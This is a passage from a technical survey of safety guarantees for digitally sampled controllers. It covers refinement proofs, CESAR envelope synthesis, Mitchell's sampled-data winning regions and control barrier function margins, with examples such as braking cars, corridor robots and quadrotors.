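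Loos and Platzer tested the approach on adaptive cruise control for two cars in one lane. An earlier time-triggered proof had taken 656 interactive steps in the theorem prover KeYmaera. The new proof took 133: 4 for the event-triggered model, 50 for the general relation and 79 for the condition on guarded commands. The prover handled the other two conditions automatically, and computing time fell by 74 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because Loos and Platzer simplified the model to fit their general programs. Their cars brake at exactly −B, while the original model allowed a range, and they removed a separate option for a stopped car to stay stopped. But the 50 steps for the general relation do not have to be repeated for the next system of the same form.

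Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, split the conversion into four smaller changes and proved them in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. Applied to the car, the changes are:

1. Delete the motion beyond the event boundary.
2. Add the clock.
3. Replace the guard for accelerating with the stricter one.
4. Replace the constraint v²/(2B) ≤ d with t ≤ ε.

The first change produces a program with the same fault as Mitsch's reckless controller, since its constraint now rules out the dangerous motion. This is harmless here because the original proof already covered the motion on both sides, and the fourth change requires a proof that the car stays within the boundary for up to ε without help from the constraint. Prebet and Platzer describe that last proof as the essence of the conversion. For the third change, it is enough to show that the new guard is stricter than the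 old one when A, B and ε are positive, which a program for real arithmetic can check automatically. Adding the clock took more than half of the prover's internal steps, but only 5 to 10 steps by hand.

### Computing the guards automatically

These proofs start from a guard that a person has already found. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) computes the guard instead. It produces a control envelope, which lists the available actions and gives a formula for when each is safe. An envelope is a shield in symbolic form, and software can check a running controller against it. The engineer supplies a sketch with blanks, and CESAR fills in the guard for each action and the region where the controller can keep the system safe.

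Differential game logic defines the best possible answer. Let Demon choose an action in each cycle, and let Angel decide when the cycle ends, up to ε later. Then

I = [((Demon chooses an action); motion for up to ε)∗] safe

Gᵢ = [action i; motion for up to ε] I

The formula I describes the winning region W of the safety game, and the guards Gᵢ describe the most permissive strategy P(s). An action's successors are now all the states the machine can pass through before the controller runs again.

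The difficulty is the loop in I, which a computer cannot unroll forever. CESAR therefore begins with a restricted game in which Demon picks one action and keeps it for good. This removes the loop, because braking again and again is the same as braking once for an unlimited time. The result may be smaller than I, but it is always sound. Kabra and colleagues tried it on a train controller based on the European Train Control System. CESAR found that the train is safe if its distance to the end of its permitted track exceeds v²/(2B), and that it may accelerate if the distance exceeds

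vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2B).

Multiplying this out gives the corrected braking rule, except that the train must stop before the limit, while the car may stop exactly at it.

One fixed action is not always enough. In another example, a robot moves at constant speed V and can only go left or down. It starts in a horizontal corridor that ends in a wall on the left. Shortly before the wall, an endless vertical corridor of width 2R leads down. The robot must go left until it is above the opening and then turn down, so in the restricted game, where the action is fixed, only the vertical corridor is safe. CESAR then allows the fallback strategy one change of action, then two, and so on, until a further change no longer enlarges the safe region. Because the environment decides when the controller runs, a strategy that plans to switch after θ seconds is guaranteed only a chance to switch at some time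 between θ and θ + ε.

With one change of action, the horizontal corridor becomes safe as far as the opening, but only if

Vε < 2R.

If the robot can cross the opening between two runs of its controller, it may reach the dead end without a chance to turn. As reaction time increases, the car therefore loses some safe actions, but the robot can abruptly lose a whole corridor. With an opening 2 metres wide and a speed of 1 metre per second, the horizontal corridor is safe for every ε below 2 seconds and unsafe at larger values.

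Part of that loss comes from irregular timing. If the controller ran exactly every ε, a robot that started at the right distance would be above the opening during one of the runs and could turn there. CESAR's model allows any gap up to ε between runs, so its winning region excludes those starting points too. A controller with a fixed period can therefore have a larger winning region than one with jitter and the same longest gap.

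CESAR can sometimes prove that its safe region is the largest possible. It computes states from which the environment can force a crash, then checks that these and the safe region together cover every state. For the train, it first has to prove that braking is always at least as safe as accelerating, which an engineer would consider obvious. It also proves that its region for the corridor is optimal. The method cannot handle systems that need endless switching. Kabra and colleagues give the example of a car that has to keep a constant speed on a circular track and can never settle on one final action.

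*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) continues work on this problem, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) does so with large language models.

### What people must supply, and where the arithmetic gets too hard

A refinement proof in the style of Loos and Platzer requires a person to prove the event-triggered model safe, choose a region E that the system never leaves, and write the stricter guard. CESAR automates the search for the region and the guards, but the engineer still has to provide the differential equations, the possible actions, the safety condition, and assumptions such as positive braking power. None of these tools can verify that the real controller always runs within ε.

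The car's guard has to hold for every t up to ε, and a computer must turn that requirement into a formula that contains only v, d and the constants. The general procedure, quantifier elimination, always works for polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, but the computation it requires can grow doubly exponentially. Kabra and colleagues reduce this computation by simplifying formulas at every intermediate stage. This let CESAR solve one problem in 26 seconds that it had otherwise failed to finish in 20 minutes, but the growth still limits how complex a system it can handle.

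The car is also an easy case because its motion has a simple solution, a polynomial in t. The general refinement proof of Loos and Platzer requires a solution that their logic can express, and most differential equations have no closed-form solution. Platzer warns that even when one exists, the resulting arithmetic can be undecidable. In these cases, CESAR looks for a differential invariant, a condition that the motion can be shown to preserve without solving the equation. Kabra and colleagues use this method for a parachute. The computed region may then be smaller than the true one, which makes the result more conservative. CESAR must separately check that at least one action remains allowed in every state of the region.

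CESAR's model also does not allow for disturbances that change during a control cycle, such as a shifting gust of wind while a quadrotor holds its command. Once the controller has chosen an action, the differential equation fixes the motion for the rest of the cycle, and the environment determines only when the cycle ends.

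## Recomputing the winning region for inputs held between samples

In 2013, Mitchell and colleagues published an algorithm that computes a region from which a controller with held inputs can keep the system safe, even if disturbances change while an input is held. It also computes the safe inputs at each state in that region. The engineer supplies the equations of motion, the possible inputs and disturbances, the safety constraint and the sampling period, but no guard or invariant.

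### The input as part of the state

Software for computing winning regions already existed, but it assumed that the controller could change its input at any moment. The 2013 algorithm gets round this by adding the input to the state. The enlarged state is the pair (x, u), which moves according to

x′ = f(x, u, w), u′ = 0.

The equation u′ = 0 keeps the input constant for the whole period. Only the disturbance w can still vary, so the safe pairs for one period form an invariance kernel, which standard software can compute. The algorithm works in rounds:

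1. Take a set S of states, which in the first round is the whole safe set K, and pair every state in S with every possible input.
2. Keep the pairs (x, u) from which the system stays in S for a full period T against every disturbance.
3. Keep a state x if at least one of its pairs has survived.
4. Start the next round with the surviving states as S.

Let Kₖ be the set that remains after k rounds. From any state in Kₖ, a controller that changes its input only when it takes a reading can keep the system in K for at least k periods. If a round removes nothing, the controller can keep the system safe forever. Every round may remove something, in which case the guarantee covers only the number of periods computed.

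After the last round, N, one more calculation finds the free region, where the agent may apply any input. It contains the states from which the system stays in K_N for a whole period regardless of the input and the disturbance. This calculation lets the input vary within the period, although the real agent has to hold it constant, so the free region may be slightly too small.

Everywhere else the shield has to restrict the agent. If the algorithm has found a state x to be safe for n periods, the shield allows the inputs

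U(x) = { u : if the controller holds u, then x(t) ∈ Kₙ₋₁ for 0 ≤ t ≤ T against every w }.

These are the inputs whose pairs with x survived step 2, so the shield can look them up while the system runs.

For a car driving towards an obstacle at 20 m/s, with a period of 0.5 seconds, the winning region begins 40 metres from the obstacle and the free region begins at 54.35 metres. Between these two distances, the set of safe inputs grows with the distance from the obstacle. Nine rounds are enough to compute these distances, because a car that has sped up to 21 m/s needs 4.2 seconds to stop, and nine periods last 4.5 seconds.

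### Why the algorithm rejects safe states

A single round is exact because it keeps a state if and only if some held input is safe for one period. Repeating the rounds introduces the error. In the Y-shaped corridor from the first section, the algorithm rejected the safe starting point (4, 4) because the falling point passes through the unsafe state (1, 1) between readings.

The first round correctly removes a patch of states around (1, 1). The second round treats this patch as forbidden throughout the preceding period, so it rejects every state from which the point has to pass through the patch, even between readings. The third round rejects states from which the point would pass through the newly rejected ones, and so on.

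In the true sampled-data winning region, safe and unsafe patches alternate along each arm, repeating every 2 units of height, the distance the point falls in one period. The algorithm instead rejects the entire arm up to a level that rises with each round, so it eventually rejects any given point in the arms.

Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012), in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability*, had already found this fault in a similar example where the controller could choose only between two sideways speeds. The fault also occurs in the corridor, where the controller can choose any speed in between, so the limited choice of speeds does not cause it.

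### Safe during the period, in the right place at its end

In 2015, Mitchell and Kaynama, in *An Improved Algorithm for Robust Safety Analysis of Sampled Data Systems*, corrected the algorithm by splitting the test in step 2. In round k, a pair (x, u) now survives if, against every disturbance,

x(t) ∈ K for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and x(T) ∈ Kₖ₋₁.

The old test required x(t) ∈ Kₖ₋₁ throughout the period. The new one lets the system leave Kₖ₋₁ between readings, as long as it stays in the original safe set K and is back in Kₖ₋₁ at the next reading. The point at (4, 4) is therefore no longer excluded for passing through (1, 1) between readings.

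Mitchell and Kaynama prove that, when the period is fixed, N rounds of the new algorithm give exactly the states from which a sampled controller can keep the system safe for N periods. The ideal algorithm therefore excludes no state unnecessarily, and any remaining difference from the continuous-time region over the same time is unavoidable. On a grid, the algorithm takes about the same time to run with or without the correction.

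The corrected algorithm can also allow for jitter. Suppose each gap between readings lasts at least T₀ and at most T₀ + J. The system then has to stay in K for the longest possible gap, and it has to be in Kₖ₋₁ at every moment when the next reading might come:

x(t) ∈ K for 0 ≤ t ≤ T₀ + J, and x(t) ∈ Kₖ₋₁ for T₀ ≤ t ≤ T₀ + J.

Setting T₀ = 0 and J = T recovers the 2013 algorithm's test. Although that algorithm was designed for a fixed sampling period, it therefore tolerates jitter of up to a whole period. The next reading may come at any time up to T, as in the time-triggered models of the previous section. The algorithm can still be used for controllers that run at irregular times, but with a regular clock it unnecessarily excludes states from the winning region.

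### How jitter removes safe states

CESAR's corridor robot lost some of its safe starting points because its controller might run at irregular times. Mitchell and Kaynama measure this effect in a similar example. A point can move up, right or diagonally between the two, but it can never stop. It starts in a horizontal duct 0.2 units high and must turn up a chimney 0.5 units wide, then right into another duct. Its top speed is 1, and the longest gap between readings is always 1.

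If the gap is always exactly 1, the safe states in the first duct form patches about one unit apart, each as wide as the chimney (0.5 units). From each patch, the point takes one of its readings below the chimney and can turn there.

If each gap can last anywhere from 0.9 to 1, fewer states are safe, even though the controller never reads less often than before and usually reads more often. The patch nearest the chimney shrinks to a width of 0.4 and the next one to 0.3, because uncertainty about the reading times adds up from one period to the next. With gaps between 0.8 and 1, almost none of the duct is safe for five periods.

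The extra readings do not help because the controller cannot count on them. If a reading comes early, the point may still be just short of the chimney, and by the next reading it may have passed the chimney. The point can hardly slow down inside the duct, so a different strategy would not recover much. In general, Mitchell and Kaynama prove that the computed region is safe under jitter, but they prove that it is the largest possible only for fixed periods. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) develops M-step hold invariance, a related idea for discrete-time systems that engineers can use to check constraints when the control rate varies.

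### When a longer period costs states as well as actions

Sampling left the car's winning region unchanged because the controller can hold full braking until the car stops. Mitchell and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, sampling barely changes the results for the double integrator, the standard model of an object whose controller sets its acceleration.

They therefore test their method on a double integrator in which the effect of the input depends on position:

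x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = cos(2πx₁)·u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

Here x₁ is the position, which must stay between −4.5 and 4.5, and x₂ is the velocity, which must stay between −2 and 2. The cosine changes sign every half unit, so the input that brakes the object in one place accelerates it a little further on.

Suppose the object is at position 0.24, moving right at speed 1.99, and the period is 0.3. The cosine is still slightly positive, so a continuous-time controller brakes with u = −1 and switches to u = 1 at position 0.25. If a digital controller holds u = −1 for the whole period, the object accelerates after position 0.25 and breaks the speed limit, reaching about 2.14 before the next reading. The controller should instead hold u = 1, which speeds the object up very slightly at first and then slows it to about 1.83. Sampling can therefore change which action is safe, and an engineer cannot always fix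 a continuous-time strategy by applying the same command earlier.

Mitchell and colleagues computed the regions for sampling periods of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 and compared them with the continuous-time result. The free region is much larger in continuous time, because a continuous-time controller can always choose an input that slows the object. As the sampling period grows, there are fewer states from which the controller can keep the object safe. At a period of 1.0, an object moving at speed 1 crosses a full cycle of the cosine between samples, so any held input speeds the object up about as much as it slows it down.

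Engineers cannot always sample faster. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) gives the example of clinical trials for type 1 diabetes in which the controller could administer insulin only every 30 minutes. It also points out that some controllers solve an optimisation problem at each reading, and that a faster rate makes this problem much larger.

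### Computing the region on a grid

To run the algorithm on a computer, Mitchell and colleagues represent each set by a function that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it, and store the function's values on a grid of states. As the algorithm works backwards through a period, the function changes according to a Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation, which the computer solves approximately. This method handles nonlinear motion, but the memory and computation it needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 200 grid points per variable, two variables need 40,000 points and six need 64 trillion.

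Although the input is added to the state, it never changes during a period, so the computer can treat each input value separately, and a few values are enough. The examples used 3 to 7 input values, against 60 to 200 grid points for each state variable. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this reduced the computing time from hours to seconds. Leaving out input values can make the region smaller than necessary but not unsafe, because every remaining state has a safe input among those tested.

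Solving the equation approximately is a more serious problem, because the errors can go in either direction and the computer may place an unsafe state inside the region. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their numerical implementation "does not maintain that guarantee" of safety, which they proved for the ideal algorithm. They chose this implementation for convenience and because such methods had been accurate in practice. Sound methods exist, but they are less accurate on the same grid. The 2015 proof of exactness also applies only to the ideal algorithm, while the published pictures of the corridor and the duct come from the same kind of approximate solver. A shield built directly from these numbers would rely on methods well tested in similar cases, but it would not be proved safe.

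### Ellipsoids and a quadrotor

Mitchell and colleagues also offer a version that replaces the grid with ellipsoids. An ellipsoid in d dimensions needs only a centre and a d × d matrix, and the amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of d. The method requires linear motion. Most steps produce a set that is not an ellipsoid, which the algorithm replaces with an ellipsoid that fits inside. The errors are therefore on the safe side, apart from rounding errors, which Mitchell and colleagues found harmless unless the ellipsoids became extremely thin. The drawback is that the method is conservative, and an ellipsoid may shrink to nothing even though the true region is not empty. Starting again from another direction may then give a better fit.

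Mitchell and Kaynama used ellipsoids to keep a quadrotor between the floor and the ceiling of a room. The quadrotor had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 metres high and keep its vertical speed below 1.5 metres per second, and its controller could change the command ten times a second. The thrust depends on the square of one of the state variables, so the motion is not linear. They replaced the nonlinear model with a linear approximation near hovering and treated the difference, an acceleration of at most 0.1 metres per second squared, as a disturbance. A region that is safe against every such disturbance is also safe for the nonlinear model.

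Both versions of the algorithm computed the states from which the quadrotor can stay safe for one second, or ten periods. The corrected version found a clearly larger region, in 5 minutes instead of 173. Mitchell and Kaynama warn that the longer time is probably exaggerated, because the older program called a software package repeatedly in a loop, which in their experience slows the computation. The corrected algorithm is still likely to be faster, since only the first period needs the harder calculation of states that stay inside a set, and the rest need a simpler one. The larger region is also hard to attribute to the corrected test alone, because the new program also fitted its ellipsoids better.

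In the quadrotor example, each ellipsoid covers pairs of states and inputs. When Mitchell and Kaynama chose the ellipsoids only to cover as many states as possible, the sets of safe inputs became much smaller, while the region of states did not grow noticeably. Giving the inputs a weight of just 1 per cent avoided this. A designer who measures permissiveness only by the size of the region could therefore end up with a shield that allows the agent few actions.

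### Building the region from sampled points

Kaynama and colleagues criticise the ellipsoids because the approximation worsens quickly as the safety horizon grows. Their own method also requires linear motion, but it tests individual states. It starts from a state known to be safe, picks a random direction and searches along it for the last state that passes a safety test. Repeating this gives points near the boundary of the region. The method then takes their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them.

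Filling in the space between the points is valid because the dynamics are linear and the sets of safe states and possible inputs are convex. If one sequence of inputs is safe from state a and another is safe from state b, their average is safe from the midpoint of a and b.

The safety test searches for a sequence of held inputs that keeps the system far enough inside the safe set at every reading. If M is the greatest speed at which the state can move, it moves at most MT in a sampling period of length T, so a state at least MT from the edge at one reading cannot leave the safe set before the next. When the safe set and the input set are bounded by flat faces, the test is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. A further margin covers the error from approximating the motion in discrete time.

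Kaynama and colleagues applied the method to a quadrotor model with 12 state variables and a controller that runs ten times a second. The quadrotor travels half a metre between readings at its top speed of 5 metres per second. The guarantee covers two seconds of flight. Each boundary point took about 3 seconds to compute, so the largest region, with 3,000 points, took about two and a half hours.

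The method also computes an outer set that contains the true sampled-data winning region. No controller with the given sampling period can keep the system safe for the chosen time from a state outside this set. The gap between the inner and outer sets therefore limits how conservative the method can be, which is otherwise hard to measure.

More points reduce the gap, but slowly in high dimensions. With N points in d dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(d−1)). Halving it takes about 1.4 times as many points in two dimensions and 45 times as many in twelve. Some loss remains with any number of points, because the method requires the margin MT even where the system moves slowly or away from the edge. Only a shorter sampling period reduces this remaining loss.

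The method does not yet account for disturbances. Kaynama and colleagues suggest enlarging the margin to cover them, which would be safe but more conservative.

| Method | Motion | Disturbances | Cost with d state variables | Errors on the safe side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Linear or nonlinear | Yes | Exponential in d | Not guaranteed |
| Ellipsoids | Linear | Yes | Roughly d³ | Yes, apart from rounding |
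| Sampled boundary points | Linear, convex constraints | No | Less than d³ per point, but many points for high accuracy | Yes |

Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations*, rated the accuracy of grids as excellent and that of ellipsoids as only fair. He still preferred to keep developing ellipsoids because they can handle disturbances and held inputs, and can supply the safe inputs that a shield needs. A rival method based on support vectors, which describe a convex set by points on its boundary, was more accurate and seemed faster, but it worked only in discrete time and could not yet provide a controller.

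Both quadrotor guarantees last only a second or two. *Computing Safe Sets of Linear Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) removes this limit for linear systems. It first computes a set in which a digital controller can keep the system forever, then a larger set from which the controller can steer the system into the first in finite time. The method allows for uncertainty, and its test cases include a platoon of vehicles.

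### Using the continuous-time region with a one-period warning

Many engineers still start from a continuous-time region because the software for computing it is mature. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes the usual way to apply such a region, a least-restrictive filter. The agent acts freely until the system is at risk of leaving the region, and then a safe controller overrides it. As the braking car showed, a digital filter that waits until the system reaches the boundary reacts too late, so engineers often add a margin and tune it by hand.

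*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) computes the margin instead. The filter takes over as soon as some combination of input and disturbance could carry the system out of the continuous-time region within one period. The same calculation defines the free region of Mitchell and colleagues, but here it starts from the continuous-time region. In a simulation, a robot moved at 0.3 metres per second among round obstacles and updated its steering every 0.2 seconds. It hit an obstacle with the ordinary filter and avoided it with the expanded one.

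The expanded filter ensures that the safe controller takes over in time, but the safe controller must then hold each of its own commands for a whole sampling period. Here the proof relies on a continuous-time result that the controller can keep the system inside the region from any state in it. This is harmless for the braking car, since full braking stays correct, but not for the double integrator with the position-dependent input. At position 0.24 and speed 1.99, the continuous-time controller chooses u = −1, and holding that input breaks the speed limit. A filter for such a system has to choose from the inputs that are safe to hold for a whole period, and finding them requires the sampled-data calculation.

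The continuous-time controller can also be safe without recomputation if sampling is fast enough. *Reach-Avoid Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility via Input Constrained Backstepping* (2026) proves this for controllers that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. Under its conditions, there is a limit T* such that the guarantee remains valid with inputs held between samples for every sampling period shorter than T*.

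### Learned value functions

For systems with many state variables, researchers have begun to replace the grid with a neural network. The network learns a value function V(x), the minimum distance from the unsafe set that the controller can guarantee when it starts at x. Distance is negative inside the unsafe set, so the winning region contains the states with V(x) > 0. The network is exact only in the limit where its training error vanishes everywhere, and if it overestimates V, it may classify an unsafe state as safe. *ConDR* (2026) therefore trains the network towards a function that lies below the true one, so that errors should make the region too small rather than too large.

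ConDR works in continuous time. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learn the value function in discrete time, which is closer to the way a digital controller works. Let ℓ(x) be the distance of x from the unsafe set, and let f(x, u, d) be the state one step later under input u and disturbance d. With k as the step number, the value function satisfies

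V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) ).

The controller commits to u before the disturbance responds, as in the sampled-data kernel. Feng and colleagues computed value functions for test problems with up to 80 dimensions, far more than grid methods can handle. They also trained a safety filter for a small racing car on more than 16,000 sensor inputs. The filter avoided collisions on a physical car and on tracks that were not used in training.

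The formula measures distance only at the steps, so on its own it would not detect a robot that crosses a forbidden strip between two readings. Covering this case would require replacing ℓ(x) with the distance along the path. Another risk is that the network classifies unsafe states as safe. Feng and colleagues give more weight in training to states where simulation reveals this error, which makes it less likely but does not rule it out.

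Proofs like those in the previous section can rule them out, and some researchers now combine such proofs with numerical methods. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) presents a pipeline that starts from zonotopes, a class of symmetric polytopes that computers can handle efficiently in high dimensions, and produces proof certificates for safe control envelopes.

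## Margins for barrier functions under held inputs

Recomputing the winning region requires a large calculation before the machine runs, while barrier functions leave more of the computation to run time. The engineer chooses a function h that describes a safe set, and at each reading a filter checks whether the proposed input satisfies an inequality. In continuous time, satisfying the inequality at every instant guarantees safety. When inputs are held between readings, the inequality needs a margin, and a margin larger than necessary can rule out most of the safe set.

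### The barrier condition

Let h(x) be positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Write ḣ(x, u) for the rate at which h changes in state x under input u. The barrier condition is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, more slowly closer to it, and not at all on the boundary itself. For many machines ḣ is linear in u. The filter can then find the permitted input closest to the agent's proposal by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly enough to repeat at every reading.

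The robot that hit a wall in an earlier example obeyed this condition only at the moment it took its reading. In that example, h was the distance d to the wall and α(h) was 3h, so the condition limited the robot's speed to 3d.

### Two ways to measure a margin

One repair is to make the condition strict enough at each reading that it stays true until the next. Let Δ be the greatest speed at which the state can move, so that it moves at most TΔ in a period. If ḣ + α(h) changes by at most l per unit of movement, it can fall by at most lTΔ before the next reading. The filter therefore requires

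ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) + ν, with ν = lTΔ.

Breeden and colleagues write the same conditions with the sign of h reversed. They call ν the controller margin, which measures how much stricter the condition has become. Their physical margin is the largest value of h at which the stricter condition no longer lets h fall, and it measures how much of the safe set the system may be unable to enter.

Suppose the robot's top speed is 30 centimetres per second in either direction and its control period is half a second. It moves at most 15 centimetres per period, and the permitted speed changes by 3 centimetres per second for each centimetre of distance from the wall. The controller margin is therefore 45 centimetres per second, and the new speed limit is 3d − 45. The robot may approach the wall only while it is more than 15 centimetres away, so the physical margin is 15 centimetres. A steeper α would not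 reduce the physical margin, because the controller margin would grow in the same proportion.

### Three constructions and an earlier bound

Breeden and colleagues started from a bound that Shaw Cortez and colleagues had derived for robotic grasping. It has the same form, but in place of the distance TΔ it uses

(Δ/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1),

where l₂ is a second bound on how fast the condition can change. This expression grows exponentially with the period, although a state whose speed never exceeds Δ cannot move further than TΔ. The first new construction simply replaces the exponential with TΔ.

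The second construction takes the largest fall in ḣ + α(h) over the states the system can reach within one period, instead of multiplying separate worst cases. The idea came from the 2020 paper *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*.

Each construction has a global and a local version. The global version uses one margin for the whole safe set, and an engineer can compute that margin in advance. The local version recomputes the margin at each reading from the states reachable within the next period. The local margin is never larger than the global one for the same α, but the controller must find and search the reachable states while the machine runs.

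### Bounding the curvature

The third construction drops the requirement that the barrier condition hold between readings. Safety requires only that h stay at or above zero, so the filter can use a prediction of h itself.

Let η ≥ 0 be a bound on how strongly h can curve downwards during the period, so that its second derivative never falls below −η. If τ is the time since the reading, then

h(τ) ≥ h(0) + τḣ(0) − ½ητ².

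The filter requires, for some γ between 0 and 1,

ḣ(0) ≥ −(γ/T)h(0) + ½Tη.

Substituting this into the prediction gives

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(0) + ½ητ(T − τ).

Both terms on the right are at least zero for every τ from 0 to T, so the system stays safe between readings as well as at them. γ limits how much of h the system may use up in one period. With γ = 1, the system may reach the boundary.

The controller margin is now ½Tη, and Breeden and colleagues prove that it is at most half that of the first construction. The physical margin improves much more. The condition stops h from falling when (γ/T)h = ½Tη, which gives

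physical margin = ηT²/(2γ).

One factor of T comes from the controller margin, and the other comes from α(h) now being (γ/T)h, which gets steeper as the period gets shorter. The first two constructions cannot benefit from a steeper α in this way because they require the condition to hold throughout the period. A steeper α makes the condition change faster, which increases their controller margins, so their physical margins shrink only in proportion to T.

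For the robot, h changes linearly while the speed is constant, so η is zero. With γ = 1, the speed limit is d/T, or 2d for a half-second period. From 10 centimetres away, the robot may drive at 20 centimetres per second, which brings it exactly to the wall at the next reading. Its original limit of 3d failed only because 3 is greater than 1/T.

The braking car does have curvature. Let h = d − v²/(2B), the distance left over after full braking. If the car holds an acceleration a, then ḣ = −v(1 + a/B), and the second derivative of h is −a(1 + a/B). The strongest downward curvature occurs at full acceleration, so η = A(1 + A/B). With γ = 1 the condition becomes

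h ≥ vT(1 + a/B) + ½AT²(1 + A/B).

For a = A, this condition is the corrected braking rule from the time-triggered proof. For any other command it is slightly too strict, because the curvature bound is fixed before the filter picks a command and so has to cover all of them. With A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.5, the condition forbids even full braking when h is below 0.35 metres, although full braking is safe there. At a period of 0.1 seconds, this threshold falls to 1.4 centimetres.

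If α is linear, the first construction would not let h decrease anywhere in a range more than 40 metres wide for the same car at 20 m/s with a half-second period. The range is this wide because the construction multiplies the greatest sensitivity of h to any change of state by the most the state can move, even though h is most sensitive to the car's speed and most of the movement is in its position.

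### The unicycle and the corridor

Breeden and colleagues tested the constructions on a unicycle, the standard model of a wheeled robot that drives forwards and steers. It had to pass an obstacle of radius 10 at speeds up to 5, with a turning rate of at most 0.25 radians per second. The global margins were as follows.

| Construction | Controller margin, T = 0.1 s | Physical margin, T = 0.1 s | Physical margin, T = 0.01 s |
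|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bound | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 |
| First | 570.3 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Second | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

The physical and controller margins in the table sometimes belong to different controllers. The physical margins are the lowest that any choice of α could approach, while the controller margins come from the simulations, which used α(h) = h for every construction except the third. With that α, the first construction's physical margin is also 570.3, so the robot could move toward the obstacle only while hundreds of units away from it. In the simulation, the robot turned away from its target with the first construction, even in its local version, and with the earlier bound. With the second and third constructions, it got past the obstacle.

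A second obstacle then left a corridor 0.3 units wide. A robot in the middle is 0.15 from either side. The second construction's global physical margin is much larger than that distance, while the third's is 0.013. The robot drove through under both versions of the third construction but stopped under the local version of the second, which was the best of the other methods.

The other test turned a spacecraft towards a target while keeping an instrument pointed away from an object such as the sun. The third construction's global controller margin was larger than the local margins of the first two, but its path came closest to the forbidden zone of the three because its physical margin was much smaller. The controller margin alone therefore does not reliably show how much of the safe set a shield lets the system use.

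### When a permitted input exists

All these proofs assume that the filter finds an input that satisfies the stricter condition at every reading. Breeden and colleagues give a sufficient test for the third construction. Suppose there are positive numbers Γ and m such that, in every safe state, some available input achieves

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −Γh(x) + m.

Let M be the largest downward curvature of h anywhere in the safe set. A permitted input then always exists if

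T ≤ γ/Γ and T ≤ 2m/M.

On the boundary, where h is zero, the test requires that the controller can push the system back inside at rate m or faster. The second limit on T ensures that this push is larger than the effect of the curvature.

The braking car fails the test because no command makes h rise on the boundary of its winning region. Full braking only keeps h at zero, so no positive m exists. If the car accelerates from the closest distance the rule allows, it reaches the next reading with h = 0, where the formula permits no command. Full braking is still safe there, but the filter's inequality does not show it, so an engineer would have to add full braking as a separate fallback with its own proof.

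Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, meet the same problem with barriers that a computer finds automatically. Their program searches for a polynomial barrier together with a controller that keeps the continuous-time system inside it. They then add the local curvature margin for digital use, with a condition of the form ḣ ≥ −rh + ½Tη. The rate r has to lie between two limits:

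λ̄ ≤ r ≤ 1/T.

The upper limit stops the system from using up more than h in one period. The lower limit λ̄ comes from the synthesis and ensures that the controller found with the barrier satisfies the condition before the margin is added. If the period is too long, no rate meets both limits. Within the range, a higher rate makes the filter intervene less.

The lower limit does not guarantee that an input exists that also satisfies the condition with the margin. Chaubey and colleagues explain that guaranteeing this would require a reserve of inward motion on the boundary, which shrinks the certified set. Their filter found a safe input throughout every simulated run of a turning vehicle and a planar multirotor, but these runs do not prove that it would find one in every state.

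### Constraints on position when the input is acceleration

A further difficulty arises when the input affects h only indirectly. If h is a distance and the controller sets an acceleration, the input does not appear in ḣ, so the barrier condition does not restrict it. Such a constraint has a high relative degree, meaning that h must be differentiated more than once before the input appears. The usual solution is to define a second function, ψ = ḣ + α₁(h), and apply the barrier condition to ψ. If ψ never becomes negative, then ḣ ≥ −α₁(h), which is a barrier condition on h.

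Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, apply the curvature margin to the last function in such a chain. They tested it from four starting directions on a unicycle robot whose controller sets the acceleration and turning rate every 0.1 seconds. The robot had to get around an obstacle of radius 1 and reach a target on the far side within 5 seconds. With the ordinary continuous-time condition, the robot crossed the obstacle's boundary when it started out facing the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side. With the margin, it never crossed the boundary, but for all four starting directions the program reached a point where no input satisfied every constraint.

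A relaxed version succeeded in all four cases. With the settings in this test, the strict version lets ψ fall by at most about 18 per cent per period. When no input meets that limit, the relaxed version can lower the minimum allowed ψ as far as zero, which is equivalent to raising γ from 0.18 to 1 in the third construction. It keeps the curvature margin, so the proof of safety between readings still applies. The relaxation therefore removes conservatism that came from the choice of α rather than from sampling. It cannot guarantee that an input exists, and the proof depends on a valid curvature bound, which Liu and colleagues approximate from a few points in each period.

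The simpler Lipschitz margin is still used where several machines interact. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) applies it to barriers whose value is a matrix instead of a number, for groups of agents that may include adversaries.

### Checking the next state

Zero-order barrier functions avoid derivatives of h altogether. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, predict the state at the next reading and require, in the linear case,

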